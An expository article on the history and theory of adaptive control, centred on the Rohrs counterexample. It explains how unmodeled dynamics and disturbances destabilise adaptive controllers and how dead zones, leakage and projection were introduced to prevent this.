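# Why adaptive controllers lost stability in the 1980s, and what this means for controllers that learn online

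## How an adaptive controller works and what had been proved by 1980

An adaptive controller is a feedback controller that changes its own parameters while it runs, using measurements of the system it controls. Control engineers call that system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a paper machine or one joint of a robot. The field dates from the 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that certain adaptive controllers keep every plant of a given class stable, from any starting condition. A few years later, Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT showed that small disturbances, together with fast plant behaviour missing from the design model, could make the same controllers unstable. This failure is still relevant because some of today's learned controllers also update themselves in operation.

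### Feedback, gain and lag

A feedback controller measures the plant's output, compares it with a command and acts on the difference. For example, a motor's speed y might follow the input u with a time constant of one second, so that dy/dt = −y + u. If the controller applies u = k(r − y), where r is the commanded speed and k is a gain, the speed settles at k/(1 + k) of the command. A gain of 10 leaves an error of 9 per cent and a gain of 100 leaves 1 per cent. The motor also responds faster as k rises, and in this model it remains stable however large k becomes.

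A real motor has an amplifier and a speed sensor, each of which might add a further time constant of 0.1 seconds. A sinusoid travelling round the loop then leaves each stage smaller and later than it entered. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip changes the sinusoid's amplitude, and the phase lag is the delay over that trip, expressed as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. At a lag of 180°, peaks have become troughs, so a correction that should oppose a deviation arrives half a cycle late and reinforces it. The oscillation grows if the loop gain at that frequency is above one and dies away if it is below one.

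For this motor the lag reaches 180° at about 11 radians per second, where the three stages together shrink a sinusoid by a factor of 24.2. Any k above 24.2 therefore makes the loop unstable. At k = 10 the gain could rise by a factor of 2.4 before that happens, and this factor is the gain margin. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where its gain equals one, here about 30°. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that every physical system has fast dynamics of this kind, and that designers of non-adaptive controllers allow for them by limiting the bandwidth and keeping good margins. The designer can calculate both margins because k is fixed.

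### A controller that tunes its own gains

Fixed gains suit a plant that stays the same. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the early interest in adaptation to autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which behave so differently across their range of speeds and altitudes that constant gains could confine them to a small part of it. Industrial plants were a similar motive, because they age and drift until the original tuning no longer fits.

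In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed the MIT rule. While the plant runs, the rule adjusts the controller's parameters by gradient descent, changing them in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error between the plant's output and a desired output. The rule could make the system unstable, especially when there was enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. During the 1960s several researchers therefore started from the stability proof they wanted and chose an update rule that made the proof valid.

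The result was model reference adaptive control (MRAC), and a first-order case contains most of the ideas. Let the plant be

dy/dt = −a y + b u,

where a and b are constants that the designer does not know. The designer specifies the wanted behaviour as a reference model,

dy_m/dt = −a_m y_m + b_m r, with a_m > 0,

and uses the control law u = k_y y + k_r r. If the gains had the values K_y = (a − a_m)/b and K_r = b_m/b, the plant would behave exactly like the model. Nobody can compute these values without a and b. The controller instead forms the tracking error e = y − y_m and adjusts both gains continuously:

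dk_y/dt = −γ e y and dk_r/dt = −γ e r, for b > 0.

The positive constant γ sets the speed of adaptation. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies. For example, if the output is above the model's output, k_r r is too large. The rule then lowers k_r if the command r is positive and raises it if r is negative, because the product e·r changes sign with r. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that this is the plain gradient rule when the error depends directly on the parameters. Here a dynamic system lies between the parameters and the error, so the same formula needs a separate justification.

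For example, if a = −1 and b = 2, the plant is dy/dt = y + 2u. It is unstable by itself because any small deviation in y grows when u is zero. With a_m = b_m = 3, the ideal gains are K_y = −2 and K_r = 1.5. An adaptive controller can start with both gains at zero and still bring the plant under control, given only the sign of b.

In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulated the multi-gain version on a second-order system. Halfway through the run, they cut the system's damping ratio from 10 to 0.1, which turns a sluggish system into one that oscillates before settling. The gains changed rapidly and the output kept following the reference signal, though the simulation included no disturbance.

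### The stability proof and its assumptions

Subtracting the model from the plant gives an equation for the error:

de/dt = −a_m e + b[(k_y − K_y) y + (k_r − K_r) r].

The first term makes the error decay. The bracket collects the effect of the wrong gains. To show that the whole system settles, the proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and never increases as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction is the usual picture. Here the function is

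V = e²/2 + (|b|/2γ)[(k_y − K_y)² + (k_r − K_r)²].

Now differentiate. The e² term contributes −a_m e² plus b e times the bracket of the error equation. The terms in the gains, once the update rule replaces dk_y/dt and dk_r/dt, contribute exactly the negative of that second part. What remains is

dV/dt = −a_m e².

So V never rises above its starting value, which bounds the error and both gains. If the command is bounded, y_m is bounded, and so is y. Integrating over time shows that the total of a_m e² cannot exceed the initial V. Because this total is finite and both e and its rate of change are bounded, the error must converge to zero. The result is global because the argument does not require a small initial error or a good first guess of the gains.

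The cancellation is exact, and each assumption of the theory protects some part of it.

**Plant order.** The ideal gains K_y and K_r have to exist. Two gains can match any first-order plant to a first-order model, but no constant pair can match the motor to that model once its amplifier and sensor are included. For a plant of order n (one with n poles, or natural modes), the standard design filters the input and output into about 2n signals and gives each its own gain, so the designer needs to know n or an upper bound on it. Vernade and colleagues call the requirement that ideal gains exist the matching assumption, and compare it to the assumption in reinforcement learning that the best policy lies within the class being searched.

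If the gain b is negative, the update rule needs the opposite sign. With the wrong sign, the two unwanted terms add instead of cancelling.

The **relative degree** of a plant is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. A zero is a complex frequency at which the plant blocks its input. In the example the relative degree is one, so the input acts directly on dy/dt and the gain errors appear directly in de/dt. In a plant of relative degree two, the gain errors first appear in the second derivative of the error, and the product of error and signal does not cancel them.

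**The proof assumes no disturbance.** If an unknown disturbance d is added to the error equation, dV/dt becomes −a_m e² + e·d. When the error is smaller in magnitude than |d|/a_m, the second term can outweigh the first and V can rise. dV/dt also has no term that would pull the gains back.

Annaswamy and Fradkov also list as a requirement that any zeros of the plant be stable, because the controller has to cancel them to make the plant behave like the model. Cancelling an unstable zero would leave a growing signal inside the loop that does not appear in the output.

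### Positive realness as a limit on lag

For larger plants, the relative-degree assumption becomes a condition on phase. The tracking error is the response of a transfer function W to the combined effect of the gain errors. (A transfer function gives the amplitude and phase of a system's response at each frequency.) The proof for the simplest scheme requires W to be strictly positive real. For a stable W, this means roughly that the real part of its frequency response is positive at every frequency, so its phase stays strictly between −90° and 90°.

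The 90° limit comes from the average product of error and signal. Suppose one gain is wrong by a small constant amount q and multiplies the signal sin ωt. The error is then a sinusoid of size qG, delayed by a phase angle φ, where G is the size of W at that frequency. Over a full cycle, the product of this error and the signal averages ½qG cos φ. If adaptation is slow, the update rule changes the gain at a rate of −γ times that average. When the lag φ is below 90°, cos φ is positive and q shrinks, but when the lag is between 90° and 270°, cos φ is negative and q grows with each cycle.

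A first-order W = b/(s + a_m), with s the complex frequency and b positive, has a lag that approaches 90° at high frequency without reaching it, so the condition holds. Two small extra lags are enough to violate it. If W had the same three stages as the motor above, its lag would pass 90° at 2.2 radians per second, far below the 11 radians per second at which it would reach 180°, the lag that can destabilize a fixed loop. A fixed loop can also tolerate that much lag where its gain is low enough. Strict positive realness requires the lag to stay below 90° whatever the gain, even at frequencies where the plant hardly responds, which is where engineers' models are least accurate.

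The Kalman–Yakubovich lemma connects the phase condition to the proof. In a higher-order system the error has several internal components, and the controller may measure only one combination of them. The terms that must be cancelled in V's rate of change involve a weighted combination of all the components. The lemma states that a positive definite weighting that makes the two combinations equal, and still lets V decrease, exists exactly when W is strictly positive real. The controller can then use the measured error to cancel those terms.

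No reference model meets the condition when the relative degree exceeds one. Theorists therefore added a computed correction to the measured error. This "augmented" error depends directly on the parameter errors, and the simple update rule works again once a normalizing factor limits how fast it changes the parameters. The proof is much longer, and it still assumes that the plant's order, relative degree and sign of the gain are known and that its zeros are stable.

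### Small errors with wrong parameters

The proof concludes that e goes to zero. It does not conclude that k_y reaches K_y, and often it does not.

When the command in the numerical example is constant, the output matches the model in steady state for every pair of gains with k_y + k_r = −0.5, not only for the ideal pair of −2 and 1.5. The gains can therefore settle at −1 and 0.5, which makes the closed loop dy/dt = −y + r. This loop has no steady-state error, but it responds at one third of the intended speed. The difference shows only when the command changes, and adaptation then resumes. Commands that keep varying enough, a condition called persistent excitation, force the gains to their ideal values.

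Control theorists mostly counted this as a strength. Vernade and colleagues describe good tracking without persistent excitation as a notable achievement of the field, because the controller learns only what the task requires. They are right for a plant that meets the assumptions. But the proof leaves a line of gain pairs that all produce the same error, and the update rule does not move the gains in either direction along that line.

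### Direct and indirect adaptation

The controller above adjusts its gains without estimating a or b. Landau, Lozano and colleagues call this direct adaptive control in *Adaptive Control* (2011). An indirect scheme estimates a model of the plant in real time and redesigns the controller from that estimate. In the first-order case, it would estimate a and b from the recorded inputs and outputs, then set k_y = (estimate of a − a_m)/(estimate of b) and k_r = b_m/(estimate of b).

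Indirect schemes let the designer combine almost any estimation method with almost any control design. They treat the current estimate as if it were the true value, which is called certainty equivalence. If the estimate of b gets close to zero, both gains grow towards infinity, so the designer needs a lower limit on the size of b. Self-tuning regulators, which Åström and Wittenmark introduced in 1973 for plants with random noise, also use certainty equivalence and can be direct or indirect.

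### The proofs of the late 1970s

By 1980 the theory extended well beyond first-order examples. A discrete-time theorem by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines covers controllers that run on a digital computer. The controller's update rule divides each step by a constant plus the squared length of the signal vector, which keeps a large signal from causing an oversized correction. If the plant has stable zeros, the designer knows its order and delay, and there is no noise, then the input and output stay bounded, the tracking error goes to zero, and the sum of all squared errors is finite.

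Rohrs and colleagues, who would soon attack these algorithms, wrote that the field made significant progress at the end of the 1970s. Researchers proved global stability and developed a common framework for algorithms that had grown out of quite different ideas. The guarantees also required little by the standards of most learning methods. An adaptive controller needed only a few structural facts about the plant, and no training runs or period of exploration before it took over.

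The proofs assumed a known upper bound on the plant's number of poles. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs objected that no such bound exists, because a real plant always contains fast dynamics and small delays. The proofs also gave the designer no counterpart to the gain and phase margins of a loop with fixed gains. In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues reported that the adaptive control literature had not discussed how to keep bandwidth and phase margin within limits while the gains change.

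## The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs's objection carried weight because he and his colleagues had an example that anyone could simulate. The example has a plant with three poles and a controller with two adjustable gains, and the system goes unstable within seconds for some inputs and within minutes for others. Versions of the example circulated at conferences from 1980, and the final one appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in September 1985. The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, co-inventor of the self-tuning regulator, directly after it.

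### A plant with a hidden gain limit

The plant is

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The first factor, which the designer knows about, has a time constant of one second and a steady gain of two. The second factor is the unmodeled dynamics, a pair of poles at −15 ± 2j with a steady gain of one. This pair is so fast and well damped that it hardly shows in a step response. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller is the first-order one described above, u = k_y y + k_r r, with both adaptation rates equal to one. Without the fast pair, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start near these values, at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

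Suppose first that the gains are frozen. The poles of the closed loop are then the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y.

By the Routh criterion, a loop with characteristic polynomial s³ + as² + bs + c and positive coefficients is stable exactly when ab > c. Here ab is 31 × 259 = 8,029 and c is 229 − 458k_y, so the condition becomes k_y > −17.03. At that limit the polynomial factors into (s + 31)(s² + 259), and the loop oscillates steadily at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. In the designer's one-pole model, no negative value of k_y causes instability.

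With the gains frozen at their starting values, the feedback gain could grow 26-fold before the loop became unstable, and the phase margin is about 134°. Both margins are generous by the standards of fixed-gain design. However, the adaptive proof also requires the lag from gain error to tracking error to stay below 90° at every frequency, and here it passes 90° at 4.1 rad/s and 180° at 16.1 rad/s. The 180° frequency is the same for every stable k_y, because k_y enters only the constant term of the characteristic polynomial and so doesn't affect its imaginary part at s = jω, which is ω(259 − ω²) and vanishes at 16.1 rad/s.

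Adaptation adds a limit of its own. With a constant command r, both gains respond to the error in proportion to r, which amounts to an extra integral feedback of strength 2r². Near the steady state the polynomial becomes

s⁴ + 31s³ + 259s² + (229 − 458k_y)s + 916r².

By the Routh criterion for this quartic, the loop is stable at the starting gains for commands up to about r = 2.1. At r = 2, the value used in several of the simulations, the loop becomes unstable at k_y = −16.0, slightly before the frozen loop would. Above r = 4.28, no value of k_y gives a stable loop, even without a disturbance. Rohrs's thesis includes simulations at r = 4.1 and r = 4.3, one on each side of that limit.

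### Multiplying, integrating and multiplying again

The update rule multiplies the error e by a measured signal w and integrates the product to obtain a gain. The control law then multiplies this gain by w again. Apart from a minus sign, the adaptation path therefore turns e(t) into

w(t) ∫ w(τ) e(τ) dτ.

Rohrs and colleagues asked how large the output of this path can be for a given input. They measured the size of a signal over a time T as the square root of the integral of its square. The gain of the path is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs and durations.

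Let w = b + c sin ωt and e = a sin(ωt + φ). The product we then has an average of ½ac cos φ. Unless φ is exactly 90° or 270°, this average is not zero, so the integral contains a term ½act cos φ that grows steadily. The second multiplication by w produces, among other terms,

½ac² t cos φ sin ωt.

An error of constant amplitude produces a control signal at the same frequency whose amplitude grows in proportion to time. If b and φ are zero, the ratio of the control signal's size to the error's over a long time T is about 0.29c²T. This ratio grows without bound as T increases, so the gain from error to control signal is infinite. The path from the error to the adaptive gain, before the second multiplication, also has infinite gain.

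In his thesis, Rohrs sorted the published algorithms into four continuous-time and three discrete-time classes. He found that all seven contain the same kind of operator as the first-order controller, which is the simplest case. The classes include the Goodwin–Ramadge–Caines controller and the self-tuning regulator.

Infinite gain does not cause instability under the assumptions of the original proofs. Those proofs rely on the path being passive, which means that the integral of e times the path's output is never negative. The path is passive because this integral equals half the square of ∫we. A feedback loop joining a passive path to a strictly positive real transfer function is stable however large the path's gain. When unmodeled lag makes the transfer function no longer strictly positive real, an engineer would normally turn to the small-gain theorem. That theorem guarantees stability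 if the gains around the loop multiply to less than one, so it can't be used when the path's gain is infinite.

The theorem removes a guarantee but does not prove that any particular loop is unstable. Rohrs and colleagues called their argument from infinite gain to instability somewhat heuristic and relied on simulation to support it.

| Command r | Disturbance d at the output | Time plotted | Result |
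|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | slow drift, then unstable |
| 2, with a poorly damped plant | 0.1 sin 8t | 560 s | drift, then unstable |

### Growth at the frequency with 180° of lag

If the error contains a sinusoid at 16.1 rad/s, the adaptation path returns a sinusoid of the same frequency with a growing amplitude. The plant delays this sinusoid by half a cycle, which inverts it, and the minus sign in the update rule inverts it again, so it returns in phase with the error. As the adaptation path's gain rises, the loop gain at this frequency eventually exceeds one, and every signal then grows quickly.

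The first run in the table tests this with a command at the critical frequency. Rohrs and colleagues included the constant 0.3 to make the linearized system stable, and chose the large amplitude of 1.85 so that the failure would occur within a short simulation. The oscillation in the output and both gains grew roughly in proportion to time, and then the system abruptly became unstable. The gains were still well inside the stable region of the linearized system then, so a designer who checked each pair of gains as if it were fixed would have seen no warning.

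The second run used a slightly larger amplitude and a frequency of 8 rad/s, and the system showed no instability in 20 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that the lag at 8 rad/s is only 133° at the starting gains. This is consistent with their first mechanism, which requires a lag of 180°. But slow adaptation pushes gains the wrong way once the lag exceeds 90°, so the absence of instability is still puzzling.

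A designer can keep high frequencies out of the command but not out of the disturbances. In the third run, the command was constant, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 16.1t entered at the output, and the system again went unstable.

### Drift under a disturbance of any frequency

In the other mechanism, a disturbance at the output reaches the measured y and, through it, both the error and the signal that multiplies the error. When the command is constant, these two copies of the disturbance are identical, so their product has a positive average at every frequency. This mechanism therefore does not depend on a critical lag.

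Averaging over a cycle gives an estimate of how fast the gains drift. If the measured output contains a sinusoid of amplitude A, it adds ½A² to the average product of error and output, and the update rule lowers k_y. The average output then falls slightly below the command, and the resulting negative error raises both gains. Overall, k_y falls and k_r rises, each by A²/4 per second. The gains therefore move along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5, which is all that is required for the steady output to equal the command.

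For d = 0.5 sin 8t, k_y initially falls at 0.076 per second. This rate changes as k_y falls, because the loop at first amplifies the disturbance and later suppresses it. Allowing for this change, k_y should take about 480 seconds to reach −16.0. In the published run, the instability sets in before the plot ends at 560 seconds, and for most of that time the output appeared to have settled into a small steady oscillation. At 16.1 rad/s the drift accelerates, because the loop amplifies that frequency more as k_y falls. The estimated time is then only 80 seconds, slightly longer than the simulation lasted.

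With r = 0 and a constant disturbance of 3, the update rule does not change k_r, and k_y falls at a rate equal to the square of the error. As k_y falls, the loop suppresses the disturbance better, so the drift slows. A similar estimate gives about 800 seconds for k_y to reach −17. In the simulation, the output settled with a nonzero error for a long time before it went unstable. Rohrs and colleagues remarked that the controller could not do even the basic task of holding an output constant.

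In the last run, Rohrs and colleagues replaced the fast pair with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which is slower and much less damped. The disturbance was one-fifth as large as in the fourth run, and the gain drifted more slowly. But the frozen loop now failed at k_y = −4.4, so the gain had a much shorter distance to drift, and the two runs took roughly the same time to fail.

Rohrs and his colleagues stressed that any persistent disturbance, however small, causes drift that leads to instability, and found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. If a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t causes failure in eight minutes, one of 0.005 sin 8t would take about eight weeks. A controller in a plant that runs all year would still fail, and a short acceptance test would not reveal the problem.

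The first published numbers were far more alarming. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, including a constant disturbance of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ with r = 0. By the inverse-square rule, that case should take about 25 million years to become unstable. In April 1983 Rohrs and colleagues thanked Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations, and the corrected runs used disturbances of 0.5 and 3.0. Both mechanisms still held after the correction, but the results no longer suggested that any trace of noise would immediately destabilize an adaptive loop.

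### The authors' conclusion and Åström's reply

Rohrs and colleagues also softened their conclusion. In 1983 they wrote that the existing algorithms could not count as serious practical alternatives to other control methods. By 1985 they accepted using them where something else guaranteed stability, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. They still rejected low-pass filtering, which others had proposed as a remedy. According to Rohrs's thesis, filtering the plant output leaves the basic problem unchanged, and filtering the error only moves the destabilizing input to a lower frequency.

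In his commentary, Åström accepted the simulations but explained the instability differently. He did not think that infinite gain captured every aspect of the problem, and he traced the difficulty to the command. A constant command lets the two gains settle anywhere on the line k_y + k_r = 0.5, and disturbances push them along it until they are large enough for the unmodeled dynamics to matter.

A sinusoidal command determines both gains, so the line shrinks to a point. Åström supported this picture in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983) and a later paper, using averaged equations that describe how the gains slowly change. Where the point lies, and whether the gains stay there, depend on the command's frequency.

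The point is easy to calculate for Rohrs's plant. For a pure sinusoid of frequency ω, the closed loop matches the reference model in amplitude and phase when

k_r = 3(259 − ω²)/458 and k_y = −(548 + 28ω²)/458.

At 1 rad/s the matching gains are k_y = −1.26 and k_r = 1.69, close to the ideal gains of the one-pole plant. At 8 rad/s they are k_y = −5.1 and k_r = 1.28, still well inside the stable range. With these gains the loop's lag at 8 rad/s equals the model's lag of 69°, so slow adaptation would hold the gains there even though the lag at the starting gains was 133°. This explains the run that stayed stable. At 16.1 rad/s the matching gains are k_y = −17.0, exactly on the stability limit, and k_r = 0, so the controller would not respond to the command.

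Åström's account thus explains one result that infinite gain alone does not. The adaptation path has infinite gain at both 8 rad/s and 16.1 rad/s, and also in the ideal case where the proofs hold. The usual guarantees don't apply when the gain is infinite, but infinite gain is a poor predictor of which loops will fail.

More excitation does not always help. The command in the first run, a constant plus a sinusoid, was rich enough by the usual count to determine both gains, yet it destabilized the system. Rohrs and colleagues wrote in 1985 that excitation has to be strong at low frequencies to outweigh the destabilizing effects, and that an excited loop may tolerate only an extremely small modeling error. Åström similarly required the command's frequency to be low enough for the unmodeled dynamics not to matter, and its amplitude to be large compared with the noise and high-frequency inputs.

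Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) stated that parameters can drift if too much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the lag is between 90° and 270°, even with persistently exciting signals and extremely slow adaptation.

In practice, the designer of a regulator often cannot choose the command. Many industrial loops hold a temperature or a pressure constant for weeks, and this is the case in which Rohrs and colleagues found drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding probing signals or switching adaptation off. He summed this up as a common-sense rule, "don't fit a model to bad data." He also thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" as a young PhD. The same year, Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote the report *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

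### Other instability examples

Bo Egardt published an example of such a failure in 1979, before Rohrs's simulations and the dispute over them. Landau and colleagues list it with the examples of Rohrs and of Ioannou and Kokotovic as evidence that unmodeled dynamics or particular disturbances can destabilize direct adaptive control. Egardt was also among the first to look for conditions that prevent this instability. In *Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Systems* (Egardt, 1980), he gave sufficient conditions for all signals to stay bounded when disturbances are present.

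*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) uses simple examples to distinguish five types of instability: parameter drift, "linear", "fast adaptation", "high frequency" and "throughput". The Rohrs plant itself shows why it is useful to look beyond the two mechanisms of Rohrs and colleagues. A constant command above 4.28 destabilizes the loop without any disturbance or sinusoid, because a large command makes the gains adapt too fast for the plant's lag. Ioannou and Kokotovic had earlier obtained local stability results for plants with unmodeled dynamics, but only where the neglected part was much faster than the modeled part.

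An adaptive controller's gain can drift even when the plant has no unmodeled dynamics. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives a first-order plant, dx/dt = x + u + w, whose controller updates its gain at a rate of −10x². For a suitably chosen bounded disturbance w, the state follows (1 + t)^(−5/12). It shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the integral of its square is infinite, and the gain therefore falls without bound. After 5,000 seconds the gain is near −190, while the state is below 0.03. The plant remains stable because a first-order system tolerates any amount of negative feedback. Rohrs's plant would have become unstable when the gain reached −17.

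### What later analyses accept and dispute

Nguyen, who works at NASA, reproduced the first run and found the same instability. He attributes it to a lack of phase margin at 16.1 rad/s and says a different starting gain or command frequency can stabilize the loop. The simulation at 8 rad/s supports his claim about frequency. His phase-margin explanation is harder to accept for the initial controller, because the loop has a phase margin of about 134° when the gains are frozen at their starting values. Under a constant command, better starting gains would not stop the drift, only change how far the gains must drift before the loop becomes unstable.

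Other work shows that the failure comes from a family of update rules rather than from this plant. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* applies a different method, retrospective cost adaptive control, to a sampled version of the plant. The controller stabilizes the plant and eventually follows the sinusoidal command.

Some later theorems quantify how much modeling error an adaptive loop can tolerate. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that, for one class of discrete-time controllers, the effect of the starting state decays exponentially and the effect of disturbances has a finite gain. The small-gain theorem then applies, so the loop tolerates sufficiently small unmodeled dynamics. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves a guarantee of the same form for nonlinear plants with random noise, which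 holds as long as the unmodeled part stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may fit the plant more closely, leaving less unmodeled, but it can also lower the threshold.

The original criticism has held up well. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) still cites Rohrs and colleagues on the lack of robustness in 1970s adaptive controllers. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues judged that most replies published in the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or local, and that many relied on a persistently exciting command. They proved that, for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's own, all signals stay bounded from any starting condition and for any command. To prove this, they had to add a projection to the update rule to keep the gains inside a preset bounded set.

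## Changing the update rule: dead zones, leakage and projection

Projection, which Hussain and colleagues needed for their proof, is one of several small changes to the update rule that control theorists developed, mostly between 1979 and 1987. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain them by comparing parameter drift with windup. An ordinary integral controller adds up its error over time, so an error that never disappears drives the controller to its limit. A persistent disturbance winds up an adaptive gain in the same way. All the changes limit this integration, but they differ in what the designer must know and in their drawbacks when no disturbance is present.

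### A loop with one gain

As an illustration, let the plant be

dx/dt = u + d,

where d is a disturbance and the controller should hold x at zero. The designer assumes that u equals −kx. In fact the signal −kx passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each before it reaches the plant. The update rule is

dk/dt = x².

This is the rule for k_y from the first-order example, with the command set to zero and the sign of the gain reversed. Under this rule k can rise but never fall.

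With k frozen, the loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + 20s² + 100s + 100k. By the Routh criterion, it is stable for k between 0 and 20, while the designer's model has no upper limit on k. At k = 20, the loop oscillates steadily at 10 radians per second.

When d = 1, the state settles at x = 1/k, where kx balances the disturbance. As long as k changes slowly compared with x, the update rule becomes dk/dt = 1/k², so k³ grows as 3t. A gain that starts near zero reaches 10 after about 330 seconds and passes 20 after about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. Until then, the loop looks healthy because x keeps shrinking. Once k passes 20, a growing oscillation increases x², which makes k rise even faster.

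A higher gain reduces the error here, so each step of the update rule is reasonable, but only an infinite gain would remove the error completely. For a constant disturbance of size d, the time to failure is 2,700/d² seconds, the same inverse-square law that Rohrs and colleagues found.

### Dead zones

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small:

dk/dt = x² if |x| > 0.1, and dk/dt = 0 otherwise.

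Peterson and Narendra published an early version of the dead zone in 1982. In the example, k rises until x has fallen to 0.1, which happens at k = 10. Both then stay constant, and the loop remains stable.

The guarantee follows from a small change to the Lyapunov argument. Leave out the two lags and take V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/2, where K is any positive constant. With the original update rule,

dV/dt = −Kx² + xd.

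If |d| is at most 1 and K is 10, this is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.1. So V falls whenever k is changing, and k cannot drift away. The argument depends on the bound on d. If d is 2, x falls to 0.1 only at k = 20, where the real loop loses stability. If d is 3, k passes 20 after about 300 seconds even with the dead zone.

A designer who is unsure how large the disturbance will be can widen the dead zone, but adaptation then stops at a larger error. That error can persist even when the disturbance is small enough for adaptation to reduce it further.

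Dead zones also don't stop k from ratcheting upward. At k = 10 the loop is lightly damped, so if the disturbance occasionally switches between 1 and −1, each reversal sends x to about 0.28 on the other side of zero before it settles at 0.1 again. This overshoot goes outside the dead zone and adds roughly 0.03 to k, which is never subtracted. A few hundred reversals could bring k to 20. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic (1984), in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system*, analysed a similar process in simple adaptive schemes without a dead zone, where infrequent but persistent switches of a constant disturbance drive the equilibrium to infinity. They found that leakage counteracts this drift.

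### Leakage

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, gives the gain a way down. In the example,

dk/dt = x² − 0.001k.

With d = 1 the two terms balance when 1/k² = 0.001k, which again gives k = 10. The designer doesn't need to set a threshold. If the disturbance doubles, k settles at about 16, and it reaches 20 only when d is 2.8.

Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced the leakage term for MRAC in a May 1982 technical report, *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*. The term adds −σk(k − K) to the derivative of the Lyapunov function V, where σ is the leakage rate. For large k this behaves like −σk², so V decreases whenever either x or k is large. Without unmodeled dynamics, a bounded disturbance therefore cannot drive x or k to infinity, even if the designer does not know the disturbance's bound.

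The drawback of leakage is that it erodes the gain when the error is small. If the disturbance vanishes, x goes to zero and only the leakage term still acts on k, so k decays with a time constant of 1,000 seconds. After 3,000 seconds without a disturbance, k has fallen from 10 to 0.5. If the disturbance of 1 then returns, x climbs to about 1 before the gain recovers, which is ten times the error before the quiet period. If the designer has a good initial guess for the gain, making k leak towards that guess instead of zero reduces this problem.

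For an unstable plant, leakage leaves a permanent error. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u, with no disturbance, so that k must be at least 1. Leakage pulls k down until x starts to grow, and the loop comes to rest only where k = 1 and x² = 0.001, with an error of 0.03. The original rule would have eliminated this error. Ioannou and Kokotovic derived the same dependence in general, showing that without unmodeled dynamics, leakage causes an output error of the order of √σ. In some loops the forgetting and relearning continue indefinitely and appear as bursting, in which long quiet periods end in short, violent oscillations.

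The error can be large. Nguyen simulated an unstable first-order plant whose output should settle at the commanded value. With a leakage rate of 0.2, the output settled at 1.28 for a command of 1 and at 2.18 for a command of 2. The relative error was 28 per cent at the first command and 9 per cent at the second, even though the plant is linear, so a test at one command level would have been a poor guide to the error at the other.

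### Leakage that switches off

The remedy for forgetting is to apply leakage only when it is needed. With switching leakage, the term is zero while the parameters are below a preset size and grows once they exceed it. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, give a version in which the leakage increases with the square of the relative excess. If the preset size is 10 and the rate is 0.1, the example becomes

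dk/dt = x² − 0.1k(k/10 − 1)² for k > 10,

and dk/dt = x² below that. With d = 1 the gain settles at 10.9, and if the disturbance vanishes, k never falls below 10. The designer now has to know in advance how large the correct parameters might be. If the plant needed a gain of 12, switching leakage would pull against the correct value.

The e-modification, which Narendra and Annaswamy proposed in 1987, multiplies the leakage by the size of the error:

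dk/dt = x² − 0.01|x|k.

With d = 1 the gain again settles at 10. If the disturbance then vanishes completely, x and the leakage soon go to zero, so k hardly changes. But a real plant nearly always has some disturbance left. If d drops to 0.01, the balance point moves to k = 1, and the gain takes about a day to get most of the way there. With ordinary leakage it would fall below 1 within an hour. The e-modification therefore greatly slows the forgetting but does not prevent it. In Nguyen's simulation it left an error of 0.15 per cent at a command of 1, much smaller than with ordinary leakage, but it also produced oscillations whose frequency and amplitude changed when he doubled the command.

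Nguyen's own proposal, the optimal control modification, scales the leakage by the square of the signal. In the example this gives

dk/dt = x² − 0.1x²k = x²(1 − 0.1k).

The gain k now never passes 10, and it doesn't move when x is zero. But any persistent disturbance pushes k toward 10, whether or not the plant needs that much feedback, so the designer has more or less chosen the final gain.

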